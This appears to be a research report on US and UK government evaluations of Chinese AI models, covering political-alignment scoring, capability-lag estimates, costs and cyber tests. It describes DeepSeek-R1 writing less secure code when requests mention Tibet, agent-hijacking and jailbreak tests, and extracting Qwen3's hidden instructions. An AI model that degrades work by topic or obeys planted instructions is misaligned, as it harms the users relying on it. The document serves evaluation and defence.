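China's rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, require companies to "uphold core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines national unity. According to CEIAS, regulators check compliance by requiring a company to submit a test set of 2,000 questions before it launches a public service. The model must handle at least 90% of them acceptably, either by refusing or by answering within approved limits, and may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions. The company must also keep a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords.

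The limit on refusals gives companies a reason to train a model to give the official answer instead of to refuse. This may be why DeepSeek rarely returned an empty reply to Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes the same change in models that interpret pictures, tested partly on images censored from the Chinese internet. If the trend continues, counts of refusals will make Chinese models look freer even if they are not, and a measure of agreement like CAISI's will become more useful.

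### Worse code for Tibet

On 20 November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike published evidence that politics can affect a model's nonpolitical work. It asked DeepSeek-R1 to write programs and checked the code for security flaws. According to CEIAS, R1 normally produced insecure code about 19% of the time, but severe flaws became up to 50% more likely when the request mentioned something politically sensitive, such as that the program was for use in Tibet. That is a relative increase, to roughly 28%.

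A policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025) took this as a sign that Chinese models don't just follow the party line but "act on it". That wording suggests a purpose, but CrowdStrike offered an explanation that doesn't require one. As Lawfare summarizes it, training R1 to favor the party may have taught it to associate words like "Uyghurs" with bad things in general, including bad code. CrowdStrike added that other companies' models may have their own trigger words.

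Whatever the cause, a Tibetan charity that used R1 to build its website would get a less secure site. Neither of CAISI's published methods would catch this, because its programming benchmarks don't mention Tibet and its political questions don't ask for code. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party warned in a joint report that Chinese models may behave differently "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". CrowdStrike's result is a good example. CAISI could catch such differences simply by running each programming task twice, once with a neutral customer and once with a politically sensitive one, and comparing the flaws in the code.

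### Who decides what counts as propaganda?

Hartford dismissed the political findings about DeepSeek, arguing that a model trained on Chinese data will naturally reflect Chinese perspectives, and complained that NIST had not tested American models for American bias. Behind this criticism is a more general worry that it is a political act for a government agency to list a rival government's opinions and mark models down for sharing them.

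The complaint about American bias is correct, since the test covers only Beijing's positions. CAISI could also run it with a list of American talking points, though a Commerce Department office is unlikely to do so.

The argument from training data is weaker. American models also learn from Chinese text, and Ticong does not indicate that their rates rose above 3% in Chinese. Chinese companies may use more state media in training, but they also have to pass a government test of their models' political answers before launching a public service, so some of the slant is surely deliberate.

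CAISI's score for Kimi counts agreement with party talking points of any kind. NIST had written of "inaccurate and misleading" narratives, but CAISI dropped those two words when it defined the score. This weakens the usual defense of the test, which is that it concerns facts. A model that denies the killings of 1989 is wrong no matter who points it out, but some talking points are true. The party often says that hundreds of millions of Chinese people have escaped poverty since the 1980s, and a model that agrees is accurate. Unless CAISI screened out such claims, its score mixes falsehoods with facts and opinions. CAISI could answer much of the criticism by publishing the talking points it used, with the evidence against each, and by scoring false claims and contested views separately.

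Testers can also detect a slant without deciding who is right, for example by comparing how a model treats different countries. CEIAS reports that China Media Project got Alibaba's Qwen3 to reveal the instructions it was following, which contained a double standard. For questions about China, they included keeping the answer "positive and constructive", while for the United States, Kenya and Belgium the stated aim was to be "neutral and objective". Testers can also compare a model's answers in Chinese and English, or its reasoning with its final answer.

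Comparing models with one another also helps, but the result depends on the models chosen. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment* used mostly Western models as its standard and acknowledged that Chinese ones might have given different results. In another comparison, *Hawkish AI?*, Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan gave models more than 400 international crises to resolve and found DeepSeek inclined to escalate. Versions of Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama were similarly inclined, so DeepSeek's Chinese origin alone can't explain the tendency.

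The objection is therefore a good reason to improve the test and publish more of it, but not to abandon it, because independent researchers using quite different methods have also found that Chinese models treat subjects sensitive in China differently.

### No political scores in 2026

CAISI's published evaluations in 2026 contain no political scores. The May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covers cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The July assessment of GLM-5.2 covers ability, safeguards and security, and that month's assessment of Kimi K3 covers hacking and safeguards. CAISI may still be running the political test in private, as the AI Action Plan's phrase "as appropriate" allows.

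On 13 August 2026 Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick about the missing results. He called their absence a "critical gap" in the government's ability to assess Chinese AI. He also pointed out that the editor of the Communist Party's main journal had recently described AI as a tool for taking the party's message directly to foreign audiences (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

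Khanna asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda and for agreement with party talking points and censorship. He did not ask whether it would publish the results, although the lack of publication was his main complaint. Lutnick could therefore truthfully answer yes even if CAISI published none of them.

The letter set a deadline of 1 September, and no public reply had appeared by early December. Moonshot has released Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K3 since K2 Thinking, and CAISI has not published a CCP alignment score for either.

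## DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month estimate

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026, about a week after the model came out. The evaluation covers only ability and cost, and its best-known finding is that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. Other estimates from 2026 put the Chinese lag between almost nothing and seven months. The estimates differ mostly because they are based on different tests and different rules for counting the months.

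V4 Pro is an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters. According to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, it was released on 23 April under a very permissive license. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives the same release date for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest model in CAISI's comparison. China and the United States have both produced better models since, so the figures describe the spring of 2026.

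### Nine benchmarks in five domains

The scores are percentages of tasks solved, except on PortBench, which gives partial credit. The last row is CAISI's overall ability score, with its 95% margin of error.

| Domain | Benchmark | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32 (estimated) | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 74 | 81 | 79 | 73 |
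| Software | PortBench | 44 | 78 | 60 | 41 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74 | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 90 | 96 | 91 | 87 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 46 | 79 | 63 | no score |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97 | 100 | 92 | 90 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 96 | 95 | 93 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96 | 99 | 94 | 92 |
| All | Overall ability | 800 ± 28 | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 |

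CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested. It matched Opus 4.6 in science and was slightly ahead in mathematics, but fell far behind on three benchmarks. CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 hard hacking puzzles in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. In PortBench, the model rewrites a working command-line tool in another programming language and is scored on the share of hidden test cases the new version passes. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation.

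PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 are the two held-out benchmarks. CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private. For ARC-AGI-2, CAISI used the "semi-private" version, which a few outside parties may have seen.

CAISI ran V4 Pro's weights on rented servers with the settings that DeepSeek recommends. It repeated DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond test to check for configuration errors and got the same result. That is good evidence that the model was answering questions normally, but weaker evidence about the agent tests, where the result also depends on the tools and the budget.

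### What DeepSeek reported

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), presents V4 Pro more favorably. V4 Pro outscored Opus 4.6 on 8 of the 21 benchmarks that list both models and GPT-5.4 on 6 of 17, and many of its losses were narrow. From these results, CAISI concluded that V4 Pro would be about as capable as two American models then about two months old, but CAISI's own tests placed it near GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

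In the same report, however, DeepSeek wrote that its reasoning results suggested a lag of "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the best models. It never claimed a two-month lag. CAISI's eight-month estimate therefore differs from DeepSeek's by two to five months, less than the contrast in CAISI's summary suggests. ChinaTalk thought the model felt further behind than DeepSeek's estimate.

DeepSeek also ran a private test of 30 programming tasks drawn from its engineers' real work. V4 Pro passed 67%, compared with 70% for Anthropic's Opus 4.5, or 73% when Opus was allowed to reason first. Opus 4.5 was five months old by then. Thirty tasks are too few to show a real difference between these scores, but DeepSeek's own test doesn't support a two-month lag either.

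Only two benchmarks appear in both CAISI's and DeepSeek's results. On GPQA-Diamond, the two sets of scores agree closely. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek reported 80.6% for V4 Pro and 80.8% for Opus 4.6, while CAISI measured 74% and 79%, about seven and two points lower. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators' and suspects that differences in instructions, agent software and token budgets are the cause.

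### How task results become an ability score

CAISI combines results from nine benchmarks into one number using item response theory (IRT), a method psychologists developed for exams. A student who solves hard questions has shown more ability than one who solves the same number of easy questions. Because the difficulty of each question isn't known in advance, IRT estimates ability and difficulty together from the record of which students solved which questions. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions.

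Each AI model gets an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*. The chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

*p* = σ(*θ* − *δ*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*θ* − *δ*)</sup>)

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. A computer adjusts all the abilities and difficulties until the predicted successes match the observed ones as closely as possible.

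CAISI then stretches the scale to resemble chess ratings. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that 400 points correspond to ten times the odds of solving a task. On that scale the formula becomes:

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*δ* − *θ*)/400</sup>)

GPT-5.5, at 1260, is 260 points above a task of difficulty 1000, so its odds of success are 10<sup>0.65</sup>, or about 4.5 to 1, a probability of 82%. V4 Pro, at 800, is 200 points below the same task, so its odds are about 0.32 to 1, a probability of 24%. The next table adds an easier and a harder task.

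| Task difficulty | V4 Pro (800) | Opus 4.6 (999) | GPT-5.5 (1260) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 91% | 97% | 99% |
| 1000 | 24% | 50% | 82% |
| 1400 | 3% | 9% | 31% |

The same 460-point gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 produces a difference of 8 percentage points on the easy task and 58 on the middle one. Two models can therefore score almost the same on school mathematics and very differently on PortBench.

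Another advantage of the method is that it doesn't require every model to be tested on the same benchmarks. CAISI fitted 35 models on 16 benchmarks, although V4 Pro was tested on only nine of them. It weighted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally.

### How ability becomes months

CAISI plots each model's ability against its release date and uses least squares to fit one straight line to the American frontier models and another to the Chinese ones. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI defines a frontier model as one more capable than every earlier model from its country. It starts the lines with OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, because that is when frontier models began to reason at length before answering.

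The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, meaning the time since the American line was at the height that Chinese models have now reached. If the American line is *a* + *b* × *t*, with *t* in months, a Chinese model of ability *θ* released at time *T* has a lag of:

lag = *T* − (*θ* − *a*) / *b*

CAISI did not publish the slopes of its lines, but a simplified example shows how the lag is calculated. If GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, had an ability of exactly 800, and the American line ran straight from there to GPT-5.5, the line would rise 460 points in 8.5 months, or about 54 points a month. V4 Pro, also at 800, would then be 8.5 months behind. At 900, its lag would be 8.5 − 100/54, or about 6.6 months.

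On this line, the 28-point margin in V4 Pro's score corresponds to only about half a month. The margin covers chance variation in the results, but not the possibility that a different set of benchmarks would have given a different answer.

The estimated lag also depends on how it is measured. The simplified line would put a Chinese model as capable as Opus 4.6 4.8 months behind, but Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months before V4 Pro. The figures differ because Opus 4.6 lies well below the line. A comparison with the nearest model depends heavily on the irregular timing of releases, which a trend line smooths out.

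### Three benchmarks decide the result

V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, 16 on PortBench and 17 on ARC-AGI-2. Across the other six benchmarks, V4 Pro averaged 87.8% and Opus 4.6 87.2%. On those six alone, V4 Pro would appear level with a model less than three months old. CAISI reached a similar result when it looked at DeepSeek's figures.

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, traced the large gap in ability scores to the same three benchmarks. The weighting increases their influence. CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 are the only tests of V4 Pro in their domains, so each would carry a fifth of the total weight, and PortBench would carry a tenth. These three of the nine benchmarks would together account for half the weight, and the three mathematics contests for a fifth.

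Simply dropping CAISI's three hard benchmarks would be a mistake. Three is a small number, but they are the ones that can still separate strong models. GPT-5.5 averaged 92% on the other six, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher. Two models with similar scores on those six may therefore differ greatly in ability, and only harder tests would reveal the difference.

CAISI says it committed to its benchmark suite in advance rather than choosing benchmarks based on their results. This addresses the concern that it ran more tests and kept only the nine that made DeepSeek look worst. A dated public plan would let outsiders confirm the commitment. But committing early doesn't make a suite representative, because an evaluator who already knows that open-weight models do poorly on abstract puzzles can predict how such a test will shift the overall result.

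CAISI's choice of domains also reflects a judgment about which abilities count. Its suite has no tests of factual recall, web research or office work. DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro answered 57.9% of the questions on one factual benchmark correctly, against 46.2% for Opus 4.6. In a blind comparison on 30 office tasks in Chinese, raters judged V4 Pro's work at least as good as Opus 4.6's 63% of the time. DeepSeek chose those tests, and hacking and programming are more relevant to national security than office work is. But the eight-month figure is a poor guide for a company that wants a model for office work in Chinese.

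CAISI also changes its test suite over time. Two months later, it assessed GLM-5.2 without ARC-AGI-2 or any other test of abstract reasoning, so its later lag figures aren't based on quite the same measure.

### Private tests, budgets and a filled-in score

Outsiders have to take PortBench on trust, as with CAISI's earlier private benchmarks, though CAISI promised a detailed description when it published the V4 Pro results. ARC-AGI-2 is less of a problem because an outside foundation wrote it. But CAISI averaged the scores in its own way, so they don't match the public rankings, which was one of Brand and Lambert's objections. Because CAISI scored every model by the same rule, the change would bias the comparison only if it hurt V4 Pro more than the others.

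Other researchers have seen the same pattern on unfamiliar tests. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026), published three days before V4 Pro came out, lists ARC-AGI-2 among a few unusual benchmarks on which open-weight models are "very far behind". Epoch AI also cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for public ones. These observations make it unlikely that CAISI's methods caused the weak results on held-out tests.

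The IRT model that CAISI describes treats each answer as right or wrong, but PortBench gives percentage scores. CAISI does not explain how it fitted those scores into the model.

The hacking score has a different weakness because CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the 285 puzzles and used IRT to estimate its results on the rest. This method infers the model's ability from the puzzles it attempted, then uses the known difficulty of each remaining puzzle to calculate the model's chance of solving it. CAISI did not publish how many puzzles the model attempted. If it attempted 95, chance alone could move its 32% score by about nine points either way, compared with five points for the full set. Even a nine-point error would probably change the overall lag by less than a month, because hacking is only one of five domains.

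A single ability score is a cruder simplification. In CAISI's model, a more able AI has a better chance on every task. V4 Pro's ability score is about 200 points below Opus 4.6's, yet it scored higher on FrontierScience and all three mathematics contests. Most of those margins are small enough to be due to chance, but V4 Pro was plainly much stronger in mathematics than in hacking, so its overall score of 800 doesn't describe its ability in either. CAISI evidently saw the problem, because it fitted a separate scale for hacking when it assessed GLM-5.2.

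Then there is the budget. CAISI stopped each agent after a fixed number of "weighted tokens": 500,000 on SWE-bench Verified and a million on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond. The GLM-5.2 assessment gives the formula:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Total input counts text again each time the agent rereads it. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads 400,000 different ones, with rereading bringing its total input to 15 million. It uses 200,000 + 92,000 + 300,000 = 592,000 weighted tokens, which is over the SWE-bench limit. An agent with the same input that wrote only 100,000 tokens would use 492,000 and could continue.

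A fixed budget makes the comparison consistent, but it penalizes models that use many tokens to reason, even if those tokens are cheap. In its own programming tests, DeepSeek gave V4 Pro up to 500 steps and a context window of 512,000 tokens. The difference in budgets may explain part of why V4 Pro scored seven points lower on SWE-bench Verified in CAISI's tests than in DeepSeek's, though CAISI did not report how often any model ran out of budget.

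Brand and Lambert objected more broadly to the simple agent software that CAISI uses. Developers train their models to work in richer programs, such as Claude Code, which manage files and memory for them. They pointed out that benchmarks like CAISI's make it seem impossible for AI to port an application to another language, even though AI had just ported Bun, a widely used programming tool, in a change of a million lines. They wanted evaluators to test each model in the software that suits it best.

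Better software would raise the scores, but it might not narrow the gap, because American models could gain just as much from it. DeepSeek's own programming tests also used a bare setup, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files, and V4 Pro did well with it. Brand believes open models are close to closed ones in real use, while Lambert believes closed models are further ahead.

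### The cheaper model this time

In September 2025, CAISI found that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance. V4 Pro, by contrast, was cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

To choose an American model for the cost comparison, CAISI ruled out those that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks and those that cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. It then compared the two models' costs on tasks that both had solved. It left out PortBench, because CAISI's cost method can't handle partial credit, and ARC-AGI-2, because the test of GPT-5.4 mini had technical problems.

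These are the prices it used, in dollars per million tokens:

| | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro | 1.74 | 0.0145 | 3.48 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.75 | 0.075 | 4.50 |

Cached input is text that the developer's servers have processed recently and can reuse. OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal price for it, and DeepSeek charges less than a hundredth. So although V4 Pro costs more than twice as much as OpenAI's model for new text, it costs about a fifth as much for cached text.

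The cache hardly affects the cost of a mathematics problem. If the question is 500 tokens long and the model writes 20,000, V4 Pro costs about 7 cents and GPT-5.4 mini about 9. An agent's bill depends much more on the tokens it reads. The following table assumes that each model reads a million tokens and writes 50,000.

| Share of input cached | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Cheaper model |
|---|---|---|---|
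| 0% | $1.91 | $0.98 | GPT-5.4 mini, by 49% |
| 50% | $1.05 | $0.64 | GPT-5.4 mini, by 39% |
| 90% | $0.36 | $0.37 | V4 Pro, by 2% |
| 99% | $0.21 | $0.31 | V4 Pro, by 33% |

The two models cost the same when about 89% of the input is cached. Long agent runs easily exceed that. If an agent takes 50 steps and adds 2,000 tokens to its record each time, it reads 2.55 million tokens in all, of which only 100,000 are new, so up to 96% can come from the cache. A company that asks one short question about each of many new documents would pay much less with GPT-5.4 mini.

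The example assumes equal token use, and CAISI's comparison excludes spending on failed attempts because it covers only tasks that both models solved.

The heading of CAISI's cost section refers to "other models of similar capability", but the section compares V4 Pro with only one. Excluding models by their price per token could also rule out a model that costs less overall because it needs fewer tokens. The evaluation omits V4 Flash, the smaller model DeepSeek released alongside V4 Pro. Brand and Lambert called Flash the apparent star of the release and thought Pro underdelivered for its size. CAISI's result supports the narrower claim that, for many tasks in spring 2026, V4 Pro was cheaper than the nearest small American model.

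### Why other estimates are smaller

Epoch AI measures the gap with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which also uses item response theory but with different benchmarks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey of the field, uses Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. Their results look hard to reconcile with CAISI's.

| Source | Comparison | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
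| CAISI | V4 Pro and the American frontier | April 2026 | about 8 months |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | V4 Pro and the best models, on reasoning | April 2026 | 3 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
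| Stanford HAI | Best Chinese and best American models | March 2026 | 39 Arena points, or 2.7% |

Epoch's figures for 2026 compare open-weight models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons are nearly the same because almost all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed.

The four-month figure comes from a lenient rule. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model and looks for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It recalculates the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counts the open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of them. An open model can therefore count as having caught up even if it is probably worse. When Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the average lag grew to six months.

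Epoch also counts from a later date than CAISI does. CAISI matched V4 Pro with GPT-5 and counted from GPT-5's release in August 2025. Epoch counts from the last day before a model clearly better than the matching one came out. In its index, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was clearly ahead of GPT-5 when it came out on 18 November 2025. By that count, a model at GPT-5's level in late April 2026 would be about five months behind instead of eight and a half. Neither rule is wrong, since CAISI's measures the time since American developers first reached a level and Epoch's measures the time since they clearly surpassed it.

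Converting Epoch AI's data to months using a trend line brings its results even closer to CAISI's. The average gap in early 2026 was 8 index points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11, and Epoch has found that the frontier rises by about 14 points a year. At that rate, the gap equals about seven months of progress, with an interval of six months to a little over nine, which includes CAISI's estimate of eight months.

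Stanford HAI concluded that the gap between the two countries had "effectively closed", but its result measures which model's answers voters prefer. In March, the best American model, Opus 4.6, had 1,503 Arena points and the best Chinese model had 1,464. A 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. Most people's everyday questions are easy for a frontier model, so voters may see little difference between two models that perform very differently on hard programming tasks.

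The 2.7% figure, which is 39 divided by 1,464, is not meaningful because the zero on this kind of scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would cut the gap to 1.6% without changing any of the predicted votes. Stanford HAI also acknowledges that Arena rankings can be gamed, and its figures predate V4 Pro. DeepSeek's best model at that time was 79 points behind Opus 4.6.

Analysts also disagree about whether the gap is growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* interpreted CAISI's chart as showing a widening gap, but noted that the gap has stayed roughly constant on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis. It added that CAISI probably has a political agenda. Brand and Lambert also saw a widening gap in CAISI's chart, but noted that the gap in Epoch's index had stayed between about three and seven months since DeepSeek released R1.

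CAISI writes that the American frontier "tends to lead" by roughly eight months, but does not claim that the gap is widening. That impression comes from the distance between the two lines on its chart, which depends on a handful of frontier models and is sensitive to the last point. GPT-5.5, released the same day as V4 Pro, is 261 points above Opus 4.6 and would pull the end of the American line upwards. A single strong Chinese release could do the same for the Chinese line, so the chart is weak evidence of a lasting divergence.

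The Artificial Analysis index has its own bias. It combines about ten tests, and Lambert argued that Chinese developers can keep up on any test for which someone can build a similar training exercise. American laboratories pay enormous sums for new exercises, and developers behind them buy the same exercises later for much less. This helps Chinese models more on established tests than on unfamiliar ones, which matches CAISI's results.

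The choice of index can greatly change the estimated gap. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, published in July 2026, an analyst writing as scaling01 (2026) applied the same methods to the newly released Kimi K3 on two indexes. Compared with the nearest American models, Kimi K3 was about one and a half months behind on Artificial Analysis's index and about five months behind on Epoch's.

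### Looking forward instead of back

All these estimates measure how long ago American models were as capable as Chinese models are now. The White House's argument for testing American models as a preview of Chinese ones depends instead on how long it will take a Chinese model to match today's best American model. If Chinese models improve more slowly than American ones, that will take longer than the estimated lag.

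scaling01 estimated both in July. Using trend lines on Epoch's index, the backward lag was about six months. The forward estimate was that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, in about March 2027, or eleven months after its announcement. The second figure is a forecast and much less certain. It also rests on a converted score for Mythos Preview, which Epoch had not rated.

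CAISI's estimate is also limited because the V4 Pro evaluation compares publicly released models, which excludes Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic gave only to selected organizations. American developers may therefore have been more than eight months ahead in April 2026. But an attacker can use only the models they can get, and anyone with enough computing power could run V4 Pro.

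## GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3: hacking ability and safeguards in open-weight models

In July 2026 CAISI published assessments of two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The assessments focused mainly on hacking, which had been one of five subjects in the V4 Pro evaluation. Both models trailed the best American ones by a wide margin, but Kimi K3 completed an attack on an entire simulated company network in one of ten attempts. Only closed models had done this before.

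### GLM-5.2 against older American models

Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, in Beijing in 2019. The company released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment of the model on 8 July and published it on 17 July. CAISI called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. The model's overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Its hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was about four months older.

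These are CAISI's scores, in percent:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (hacking) | 21.4 | not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 39.3 | 32 (estimated) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (software) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
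| FrontierScience | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Three mathematics contests, average | 97.3 | 96.4 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 97.4 |

Outside hacking, GLM-5.2 was hardly better than V4 Pro. It never led by more than about two points, and it trailed on PortBench and one of the mathematics contests. CAISI had put V4 Pro eight months behind the American frontier, while GPT-5.2 was only six months older than GLM-5.2. Some of that apparent progress is probably due to a change in the tests, because CAISI left out the abstract puzzles on which V4 Pro had done badly. The two figures are therefore poor evidence that the gap narrowed by two months that spring.

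Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's. CAISI disagreed because GLM-5.2 did far worse than even Opus 4.6 on PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language. On the public SWE-bench Verified, GLM-5.2 scored only about four points below Opus 4.6's result from the V4 Pro evaluation. V4 Pro had shown the same contrast between public and private programming tests.

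The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested hacking with its own tasks and reached similar conclusions. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. UK AISI estimated that leading open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

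The four-month figure for GLM-5.2 is fairly reliable for short hacking tasks because two agencies found the same match using different tasks. The evidence on long attacks is weaker, as UK AISI acknowledged, because the agency has fewer simulations of them.

### Better protection against hijacking

Some of DeepSeek's worst results in 2025 came from tests of agent hijacking, in which hidden instructions turn an agent against its user. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 for this with HijackEval, a private benchmark that puts an agent in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents. The testers planted attacks in all three and gave the attacker four goals. For each combination of model, goal and location, they picked the strongest of 31 publicly known attacks on one set of examples, then tested it on a new set. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

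A developer can train a model to resist attacks that are already public, so CAISI also used an automated system that writes attacks for a particular model and keeps improving them. GLM-5.2 seemed to resist for more rounds than other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. The test covered only one goal and one route. The American models also had their outer safeguards on, whereas GLM-5.2 ran without any, as it would on a customer's own server. Part of the American advantage may therefore come from filters around the models.

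Low ability is unlikely to explain GLM-5.2's lead over the other open-weight models, since it was probably the most capable of them.

### Refusals that depend on the wording

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's cyber safeguards in two ways and got opposite results. In one, it wrote 30 hacking requests with clearly malicious or unauthorized purposes and sent them first without a jailbreak, then inside the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests either way. The jailbreak also tended to make its answers less detailed, so an attacker would have gained little by using it.

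CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten ExploitBench tasks, in which it had up to 300 turns to build a working attack from a known software flaw. The model never refused, probably because the tasks included no stated criminal purpose, which a real criminal could also leave out.

Refusing all such work would also hinder security staff, who write exploits to prove that a flaw is serious or to check that a patch works. With an outer safeguard, the developer can consider a customer's whole pattern of use as well as the wording of a single request, but someone who downloads GLM-5.2 doesn't get that safeguard.

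On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 complied less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones, and it gave more detail than the American models did. CAISI scored compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a detailed answer full of mistakes would score the same as an equally detailed correct one. The results are good evidence that GLM-5.2 has weaker refusals than the American models, but they tell us little about how much it could help someone make a biological weapon.

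### How ExploitBench works

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how well a model can turn a software flaw into an attack. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model receives a flawed version of V8 and the patch that fixed it, so it doesn't have to discover the flaw. It must then work out how much an attacker could do to people who haven't installed the patch. Google pays $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a full working exploit for one of these flaws, which gives some idea of the difficulty.

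Many earlier tests counted a crash as a success. Lee and Brumley instead divided the work into 16 steps, in five groups of increasing severity:

| What the model achieves | Number of steps |
|---|---|
| It runs the flawed code | 2 |
| It triggers the flaw | 3 |
| It gains limited control inside V8's protective barrier | 4 |
| It reads or changes memory beyond that barrier | 5 |
| It takes over the program and runs code of its own | 2 |

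A grading program checks each step by running the model's code. For the 11 steps in the three most severe groups, it also uses randomized challenges, so a model can't pass by hard-coding an answer. CAISI reports the percentage of available steps a model achieved across all 41 flaws.

Lee and Brumley published their first results in May 2026. Mythos Preview exploited 18 of the 41 flaws in their main test to run its own code, and none of the other eight models managed this with any flaw. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6 triggered 16 of the flaws but got no further.

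### Kimi K3 on ExploitBench

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. The two governments' testers were quicker: UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July. They ran only a selection of their tests because of the way Kimi K3 was hosted. These are the main results, including those from a simulated network called "The Last Ones":

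| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws on which the model ran its own code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

If all 16 steps are available for every flaw, a score of 32% means about five steps per flaw, which is what a model needs to run the flawed code and trigger the flaw. The American average of 76% means about twelve steps, enough to get well past V8's barrier.

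Kimi K3 ran its own code on 0 of 41 flaws, but it might still be able to do so on similar ones. A model that succeeded on 7% of such flaws would have about a one in 20 chance of failing on all 41. But the difference between 0 and 20 of 41 is far too large to be luck.

Kimi K3's overall hacking score is less certain than the other models' because it comes from ExploitBench alone. Item response theory, CAISI's method for combining test results, can't show how a model would do on kinds of hacking the testers left out.

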